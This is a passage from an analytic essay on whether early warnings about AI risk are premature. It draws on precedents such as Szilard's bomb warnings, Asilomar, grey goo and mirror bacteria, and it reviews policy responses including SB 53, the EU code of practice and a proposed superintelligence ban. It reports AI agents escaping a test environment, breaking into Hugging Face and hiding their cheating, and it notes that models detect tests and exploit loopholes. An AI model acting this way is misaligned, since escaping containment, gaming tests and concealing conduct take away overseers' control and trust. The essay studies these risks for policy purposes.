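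But the signs from 2023 concern only extinction. None of them would have warned of the break-in at Hugging Face, or would warn of agents taking lasting control of an AI company's computers. A fully automated economy would also be a very late warning. By then people would depend on AI for food and electricity, and Collingridge's dilemma suggests that changing course would be extremely hard. To be useful, a sign has to appear early enough for people to finish preparing before the harm occurs.

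People also have to act on a warning. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky has argued that people in such a situation fear looking foolish more than they doubt the danger. A fire alarm makes it acceptable to leave, and he thinks AI has no equivalent.

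One OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in May 2026, which was also a warning, but it didn't prevent the break-in in July. A warning sign is more useful if people agree in advance who will watch for it and how they will respond. Cotra's forecast that agents will soon be able to hide a lasting operation inside an AI company could serve as such a sign, because it has a deadline of the end of February 2027. Critics who think this ability is far off could say now what they would want companies to do if tests showed that an agent had it.

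## Earlier warnings about things that did not yet exist

It is easier to judge whether a warning came too early once a few decades have passed. Scientists have warned before about things that nobody had yet made, and four cases bear closely on AI: the atomic bomb, genetically modified bacteria, self-replicating nanomachines and mirror-image bacteria. So far only the bomb has proved as dangerous as people feared. The nanomachines are the best precedent for critics who argue that worrying about AI is premature.

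### The atomic bomb

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he was thinking about it as he crossed Southampton Row, when it occurred to him that an element that gave off two neutrons when it absorbed one could sustain a chain reaction.

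A single atom releases very little energy, so the total depends on how many further reactions each reaction sets off. If that number is *k*, one reaction leads to *k*ⁿ reactions after *n* rounds. When *k* is below 1, the process dies out. When *k* is 2, the 80th round alone involves about 10²⁴ atoms, roughly as many as in half a kilogram of uranium.

Some writers defend Rutherford. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) points out that he was discussing experiments with a beam of protons, which really were a hopeless way to produce power, and Europhysics News (2011) agrees that he was right about single reactions. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford played down atomic energy on purpose because he dreaded a new weapon. But Rutherford also made a forecast that covered every method, and it was wrong. A biography quotes him as saying that people were not likely ever to control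 atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

Stuart Russell used the story in "Of Myths and Moonshine", his 2014 reply to Lanier's essay on the myth of AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested that the danger was centuries away, and Russell answered that the idea that makes something possible can come within hours of an authority calling it impossible. His timing follows the historian Richard Rhodes, who dates Szilard's idea to 12 September, though Szilard himself gave no exact day.

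Szilard's idea came within hours of the dismissal, but the bomb was still almost twelve years away. He knew of no element that behaved as he needed. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because physicists had published the wrong mass for helium. The missing piece was fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in uranium at the end of 1938. The story is therefore good evidence that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but poor evidence that a machine can follow quickly. Russell used it only to show that a convincing argument for a small possibility deserves attention, not to prove that AI would be disastrous.

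Szilard's fear came partly from fiction. In 1932 he had read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in 1956. Szilard didn't take it seriously as a forecast, but he later said he understood what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells. The novel got the weapon wrong. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) notes that each of Wells's bombs is small and burns indefinitely. A sceptic would still have been wrong to dismiss Szilard's fear on the grounds that it came from science fiction.

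Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in March 1934. The War Office refused to keep it secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936. Szilard said he wanted to stop the idea from becoming public. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, thinks Szilard mainly hoped to get officials interested enough to pay for research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's case study of Szilard, concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

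Other physicists ignored Szilard, and Wellerstein doesn't think they were foolish. In the patent, Szilard essentially claimed that a chain reaction would follow *if* some reaction released more neutrons than it used, and in 1934 nobody knew of such a reaction. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and adds that the patent looks visionary today only to people who leave out its many mistakes.

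### Keeping fission secret

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes Szilard's other plan, an agreement among physicists to keep dangerous results to themselves. Szilard proposed it in 1935 and predicted that many people would think action premature "until it will be too late to take any action". When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, he put the idea to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious. Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

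By March, teams in New York and Paris had each found that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and a few friends persuaded American, British and Danish physicists to delay publishing their results, and the journal *Nature* was expected to cooperate. The agreement then depended on Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His group also doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and feared losing credit and research money if others published first. A mistaken news report had persuaded them that the secret was already out in America. In April they refused and published their estimate of how many neutrons fission releases. Within weeks, scientists in Britain and Germany had alerted their governments.

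The second attempt at secrecy went better. In the spring of 1940 Fermi measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it absorbs very few, so it could be used to build a reactor. Szilard asked him to withhold the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but Columbia's senior physicist, George Pegram, eventually took Szilard's side. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new fissionable element, now called plutonium. By that summer, a committee of physicists was screening all American papers on fission without government involvement.

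It is uncertain whether any of this changed the war. Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have altered its course. MIRI says the secrecy probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered because the Germans were far behind for other reasons.

Szilard's best-known action, the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that he wrote with Albert Einstein, seems to have mattered less than people think. It led to a small committee, and Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have arrived any later without the letter. In his account, the American programme grew rapidly because British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research.

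There is also a case that the alarm did harm, because a warning can be correct about a technology and still lead people to build the thing they fear. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the lessons for AGI, points out that Germany decided against a full bomb programme in 1942, so the Allies were racing an opponent who had dropped out. It argues that the main result was to bring nuclear weapons into the world sooner. If Wellerstein is right, Szilard and Einstein's letter deserves little of the blame, but fear of a German bomb also drove the people who had more influence.

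### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford University joined DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They planned to put the combined molecule into living *E. coli*. Another scientist, Bob Pollack, asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer, and Berg decided not to go on. A year later Herbert Boyer described a method that made such combinations easy, even between unrelated species. When the alarm spread, the technique existed but had not harmed anyone, and nobody knew whether it would.

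In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria a resistance gene that their species lacked, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria carry. Every laboratory seems to have complied. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, agreed on safety rules graded by risk, and judged a few experiments too dangerous to do. The US National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

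The danger turned out to be almost non-existent. In 1979 researchers reported that *E. coli* carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus was far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. Regulators relaxed the rules as results like this came in, and by 2015 few restrictions remained.

Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, asks whether the episode was a success. Its organisers didn't necessarily think that harm was likely, and a small chance of a new epidemic can justify a pause of several months. Researchers who had come from other fields and handled microbes carelessly also learned basic safety from the rules. But the biologist David Baltimore, one of the organisers, thinks that worry about engineered bioweapons probably drew attention away from natural ones, which he considers more effective even now. Critics of AI warnings make the same complaint about worrying over superintelligence.

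Grace also doubts that the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. Suppose an organism that could destroy civilisation would escape about once a month, and better procedures halved the rate. The average wait for the disaster would rise from one month to two. If the organism caused only a brief stomach ache, the same procedures would halve the harm for as long as people used them. Modest precautions are worth much less against a disaster that can happen only once, which is relevant to any plan for keeping a very capable AI system under control.

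Asilomar is a weaker precedent for long-range planning than some people suggest. Grace found little sign that anyone there was preparing for dangers more than a few years off, and the organisers deliberately excluded biological warfare and the genetic engineering of humans. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's lasting influence came from its model of scientists regulating themselves. Even that model may be hard to repeat. The scientists who met for the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025 had five broad themes to cover, including biological weapons. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reports that with such varied interests and no dominant issue, the meeting could never have had a single focused discussion like the one in 1975.

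### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed building "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would put products together atom by atom. An assembler that could copy itself would be very useful, because one machine could soon become billions, but it could also get out of control. Drexler imagined a replicator that took 1,000 seconds to copy itself. After ten hours there would be 68 billion of them, and in under two days they would outweigh the Earth if they had enough raw material. He used the phrase "grey goo" for the fear that such machines would spread across the planet and consume everything alive.

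No assembler existed in 1986. Drexler's main evidence that one was possible was the living cell, which contains molecular machinery and copies itself. In 2001 Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that mechanical fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms where an engineer wanted them. Drexler replied that his designs didn't rely on such fingers. The argument became bitter, and Smalley accused Drexler of scaring children.

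Little was done about the danger. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, drew up guidelines against replicators that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, spread the fear much further with an article in *Wired* in 2000, which the introduction to Lanier's essay still called highly influential fourteen years later. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering studied nanotechnology for the British government. They found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating machines were possible, and concentrated on the tiny particles that manufacturers were already putting into sunscreen.

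Drexler himself softened his warning that year. In a paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that a molecular factory could be highly productive without containing anything able to survive and copy itself outside. They thought nobody would make a free-living replicator by accident, because it would be difficult to design and of no use to a manufacturer. They conceded that someone might still build one as a weapon, but considered other dangers of the technology more pressing. Drexler also said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

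Forty years after Drexler's book appeared, nobody has built an assembler of the kind it described, and it is hard to name anything useful that came from worrying about grey goo. Critics expect the same with superintelligence, where a clever person describes a machine that breaks no known law of nature, works out what exponential growth would do, and frightens the public about something that never arrives. The precedent is a good one, and the comparison also applies to the growth calculations. Drexler calculated the doubling correctly, but this had no bearing on whether anyone could build the first machine.

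Szilard, in his patent, and Drexler both argued that if a certain thing existed, it would multiply with enormous consequences. Chemists found Szilard's missing reaction within five years, but nobody has found a way to build Drexler's machine in forty years. Someone reading both arguments when they first appeared could not have told from the logic alone which one would come true, so it would be wrong to blame the style of reasoning.

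### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024 Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and 37 colleagues published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed.

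A mirror bacterium might be extremely hard to stop. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and they cut proteins into pieces to trigger further defences. Both steps could fail against mirror proteins. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It could still grow, because some nutrients, such as glycerol, are identical to their own mirror images. Adamala and her colleagues concluded that mirror bacteria might cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through many ecosystems. The group, which had been sceptical at first, included immunologists, ecologists and several people who had hoped to create mirror life. Adamala was one of those people, and she gave up her own work towards a mirror cell.

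Adamala and her colleagues thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would require a large investment. Chemists have already made mirror versions of some enzymes, including one that copies mirror DNA, but a complete cell is far more complicated. The group gave the long lead time as a reason to act early. Almost nobody's career or business depends on mirror cells yet, so giving them up would do very little harm, whereas a released organism might be impossible to recall. They asked funders not to support attempts to create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. They did not object to making single mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

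Two months later, participants at the Asilomar anniversary meeting issued a statement that nobody should create mirror life. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss which earlier steps toward it, if any, should also be off limits. None of these statements is binding. Some chemists who work with mirror molecules objected that the threat is remote and that restrictions could extend to harmless research.

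Nobody can yet say whether the warning helped. If no mirror bacterium ever appears, that could be because scientists held back or because the task was too difficult, and it will be hard to tell which.

### What four chosen cases can prove

Four cases can't show how often early warnings come true, because nobody picked them at random. People remember Szilard because the bomb worked, and Rutherford's "moonshine" because he was wrong. Hardly anyone is interested in the many correct dismissals of impractical ideas. This selection bias can be very large. Suppose that scientists have given 1,000 warnings about things that did not yet exist, and that 20 came true. If historians remember 16 of those 20 but only 20 of the other 980, then 44% of the famous warnings (16 of 36) came true, compared with 2% of all the warnings.

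The opposite bias is also possible. When a warning persuades people not to build something, the danger never appears, and the warning may later look like a false alarm.

A fair sample of early warnings is hard to find. AI Impacts searched for past attempts to head off dangers that were new, distant, complicated and of little concern to leading scientists, as AI risk then seemed to be. Its page lists four examples, all concerning nuclear weapons, and Szilard was behind three of them. The page leaves open whether such attempts are rare or usually fail and are forgotten.

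Hindsight also distorts the individual stories. Wellerstein complains that popular histories leave out Szilard's errors and dead ends because a lone visionary makes a better story. Ord (2022) suggests reading the history of the atomic bomb as one traveller's account of a nearby country, which may alert later travellers to dangers but doesn't map the country they are going to.

Selection bias matters less for the objection's third premise, that a danger deserves no concern until its source exists. This premise covers every danger, so one good counterexample refutes it, however someone found it. In the spring of 1940, no reactor or atomic bomb existed, but publishing the carbon measurement might have helped Germany build a reactor, and withholding it had almost no downside. Withholding it was reasonable at the time, even if it made no difference in the end. The premise can be true only in its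 weaker form, as a rule about timing.

### Features of the useful warnings

The cases in which early action made sense differ from grey goo in some ways. The table lists Szilard's 1934 and 1939 warnings separately because the discovery of fission changed the situation so much, and it includes today's AI agents and superintelligence for comparison.

| Warning | Has the key process worked? | Could tests soon check the danger? | Was anyone building it? | Were leading specialists worried? |
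|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1934 | No | No | No | No |
| Atomic bomb, 1939 | Yes, fission | Yes, by counting neutrons | Several teams were studying it | Some |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Yes, within a few years | Yes | Yes, though they disagreed |
| Grey goo, 1986 | Only in living cells | No | No | Very few |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | In part, as mirror enzymes | In part | A few early efforts | Yes |
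| Today's AI agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Superintelligence | Disputed | In part | Yes | Divided |

These features are a poor guide to whether a danger is real. The warnings of 1934 and 1986 look almost the same, although only the first has come true, and the warning of 1974 scores well although the danger was hardly real. The features are more useful for judging whether early work can achieve anything. In 1939 and 1974, scientists could name the experiments or papers that mattered, ask particular people to hold back, and learn within a few years whether they had been right. With grey goo, there was nothing to test and nobody to restrain, so people could do little except talk about it.

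Warnings about today's AI agents belong with the useful ones. OpenAI's agents have already broken out of a test environment, and researchers can repeat that kind of test with better safeguards and count how often agents break out.

Superintelligence is harder to classify. It differs from grey goo because well-funded companies are trying to build it and have partial versions that work. In 2015 Grace thought AI risk compared badly with Asilomar because AI researchers rarely led action on it. That has changed now that Geoffrey Hinton and many employees of AI companies have spoken up, though Field's survey suggests that the wider research community remains split. The biggest difference from 1939 is that Fermi and Szilard could settle much of their disagreement by counting neutrons, while no single measurement would settle the disagreement between Hubinger and LeCun.

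Holding back would also be much harder now. The 1974 pause affected a small field for about seven months, and the organisations that paid for the research could enforce the rules that followed. A pause in AI development would affect companies that have committed trillions of dollars, and rivals in several countries would have to agree to it. Szilard's first attempt at secrecy failed because one laboratory expected the others to publish anyway. Russell says the heads of AI companies are in much the same position today.

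## How policy treats harms that have not been observed

Governments can't wait decades to find out which warnings about AI were right. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work or do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a danger it could have reduced. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", and Collingridge described much the same problem for technology in general.

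Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence on AI-generated media and computer security robust. The dilemma is worse for dangers that depend on future abilities, because researchers have only modelling, laboratory experiments and theory. Better tests would help, but models now more often detect tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

The report recommends no policies, and some of its contributors disagree in public about what governments should do, including how much evidence they need before they act. Stephen Casper, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani were in its writing group, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser.

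### Estimates that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they go through the ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a skeptic.

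An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Sometimes a theory can make up for a lack of similar events. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often a much larger one will happen. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond, so estimates rely on personal judgement and vary enormously. The table gives estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, from a tournament in late 2022 whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another.

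| Group | Lowest quarter gave at most | Median | Highest quarter gave at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting specialists | Almost 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimate of a rare danger can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster would rate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times too high. But the habit affects only about one forecast in a hundred and changes the score very little each time, so on a common scoring rule the two forecasters' average scores differ by only about 0.0001. Distinguishing this difference from luck would take around a hundred million (10,000²) forecasts.

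They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that an expert's hunch is not a reason everyone else has to accept. They therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction.

These arguments count against very low estimates as much as against Hubinger's 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, and one reader of the essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can forecast these things. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible. The reader agreed, but also wanted the policies to do good if the danger is high.

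Even the forecasting specialists' low median estimate of 0.38%, applied to eight billion people, implies about 30 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such calculations misleading, because almost any guess multiplied by billions of lives seems to justify drastic measures. They are right that the figure alone can't justify halting AI, but cheap precautions could be worthwhile even if it were a hundred times too high.

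### Resilience instead of restriction

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay from AI as Normal Technology, favours resilience, the ability to absorb an attack or accident and recover from it. It argues that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands can work for a few months at most, because the main techniques for building AI are well known and rivals soon catch up. Nuclear weapons are easier to restrict because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. The essay accepts that precaution is sometimes right, but it calls for stronger reasons when nobody has yet seen the harm, when a rule restricts people who didn't cause it, or when a government bypasses its normal procedures.

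Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to remain widely available. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for it regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents. The research organisation RAND (2026) also wants resilience to be the central goal of AI policy, and criticises governments' "wait-and-see" approach so far.

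Resilience can prepare people for harm that nobody has observed, as when a power company strengthens its grid against a hacking attack that may never come. It works best against harms like this, which leave people able to recover, and offers much less protection against a lasting loss of control. Kapoor and colleagues do want a broad mix of defences, but the case for early restrictions is strongest for the harms that resilience does least to address, such as a lasting loss of control.

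### How a demand for evidence can cause delay

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI, and said the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that holding regulation to too high a standard of evidence can make the evidence harder to get.

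One reason AI harms may go unobserved is that AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023. Lawyers also warn companies against describing dangers in writing because an opponent could use the documents in court, so a company with no duty to record dangers has a reason not to record them.

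A clean record can mislead people too. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the disaster of 1986, and that success was one reason people neglected safety warnings. Laplace's rule is crude, but it would have put the chance of disaster on the tenth flight at one in eleven.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence to the tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is only partly fair, because scientists already had good evidence by then that smoking causes lung cancer, which the industry was disputing, while nobody has evidence of that kind about extinction by AI. Ozone policy is a closer precedent. Chemists predicted in 1974 that gases used in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, and the United States banned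 most of those sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.

Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between two kinds of rule. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with AI, for example by forbidding them to release a certain model. A process rule governs how they go about it, for example by making them register a model, assess its risks or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

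Companies might object that such reports will lead to tougher laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democratic society shouldn't protect itself from information.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to burdensome restrictions based on guesswork. That objection doesn't apply to a duty to report accidents, which imposes little burden and requires no guess about extinction. Bans and licences remain in dispute, and more reports may not settle the matter. Evidence that today's agents cheat or break into computers can't show whether people could stop a far more capable system.

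### What triggers the rules

A rule can take effect after a harm occurs, once a system has a certain capability, or when someone forecasts what a system might do. The table shows which of these triggers appear in each of four recent texts.

| Text | Status | Models covered | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| California frontier policy report | Advice, June 2025 | None directly | None, but it accepts harms, tests and forecasts as evidence |
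| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A forecast for risk assessments, usually a harm for incident reports |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, July 2025 | The most advanced on the EU market | A forecast for risk assessments, a harm for incident reports |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed in September 2026 | Those with human-level abilities across many tasks | A capability |

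Newsom commissioned the California report in the same month as his veto. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write that evidence includes modelling, simulations, comparisons with past cases, and tests in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, as well as observed harm. Their recommendations included more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm. A year earlier, Bommasani had led an article asking for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, and Casper and colleagues had criticised it. The report's recommendations are close to what those critics wanted.

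According to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, SB 53 was an attempt to put these recommendations into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model has to do this in one of three ways:

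- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Nobody has to show that such an incident has ever happened, or that the model wants anything.

SB 53's requirements are almost entirely about process. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for assessing these risks and follow it, but they choose which capabilities count as dangerous, and the law sets no limit on acceptable risk.

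The word "foreseeable" avoids much of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because a company can foresee a danger without putting a probability on it. It is also a lower standard than "probable". Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* contrasts it with the standard in New York's RAISE Act, as then proposed, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. A disaster with a 5% chance could be foreseeable without being probable.

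The 10²⁶ threshold is a rough substitute for measuring capability. It includes the computing power used for training and later fine-tuning, but not the computing power a model uses to produce an answer, which Bengio and colleagues say is an increasingly important source of improvement. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules because a mistake only means that a company does unnecessary paperwork.

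SB 53's rules for reporting incidents depend more on observed harm. A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but most qualifying incidents involve actual death or injury. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so it would have to come under this exception. The agents did try to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), but lawyers could argue about whether they met the rest of the definition. The law is intended to alert the government to emerging dangers, yet it might not require a developer to report this break-in, one of the clearest warnings so far.

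The European Commission (2025) published its code of practice to help companies comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to identify risks before major decisions, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation. They must pay particular attention to loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR's (2025) example plan for companies covers any risk that could "reasonably foreseeably" cause large-scale harm. A company that assesses a training run in advance is assessing a model that does not exist yet, which is unnecessary according to the objection's third premise.

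The code also defines incidents more broadly than SB 53 does. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not the breach injured anyone, according to the law firm BCLP.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has written safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most people would call a system that only matches humans AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that some models of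 late 2026 already meet the bill's definition of superintelligence.

The new regulator would also look for precursors of such systems, including the ability to subvert shutdown commands or attack computers without authorisation, and would supervise their removal. OpenAI's agents have shown that they can attack computers, so this part of the bill covers at least one existing ability.

The bill is formally triggered by a capability, but a ban on development has to rely partly on forecasts because nobody can measure what a model can do before training it. The pause avoids this difficulty by stopping all advanced development, but it gives up much more.

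Sanders cited the break-in at Hugging Face when he announced the bill. The break-in is good evidence that a company can fail to contain its agents, but much weaker evidence that a permanent ban would work better than strict containment rules. The bill is clearly what Narayanan and Kapoor would call an extraordinary intervention, although it would go through Congress in the normal way.

### Whether future dangers crowd out present ones

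SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion exclude most of the harm AI does today, such as fraud with a cloned voice. Some critics think warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from the victims of such harm. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. An essay in Undark suggests that AI companies have a motive to warn of catastrophe, because drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs them less than dealing with the harm their products already do.

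Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks from AI, all about its immediate harms or all about its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter.

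The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't reduce ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and showed no clear change in the third. In the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

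One result gives the critics some support. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After statistical adjustment, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance, and it didn't appear in the larger third experiment.

These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about fraud or bias, at least not straight away. But a few headlines in a survey are very different from years of news coverage. And a person can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, whereas lawmakers and foundations have to choose how to spend limited time and money. The critics worry mainly about these choices, which the experiments didn't measure.

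The evidence is mixed on whether warnings about catastrophe draw institutions' attention away from present harms. The first edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues, published in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on emerging risks, partly because a United Nations panel was to consider broader concerns. On the other hand, Bommasani and colleagues note that American state legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024. Utah required some chatbots to identify themselves as machines, and Colorado passed a law against discrimination by automated systems. Nobody knows how many more such laws there would have been without the warnings about catastrophe. A researcher could get closer to an answer by counting hearings, bills and grants on present harms before and after a surge of such warnings, like the one that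 followed Coxon's resignation.
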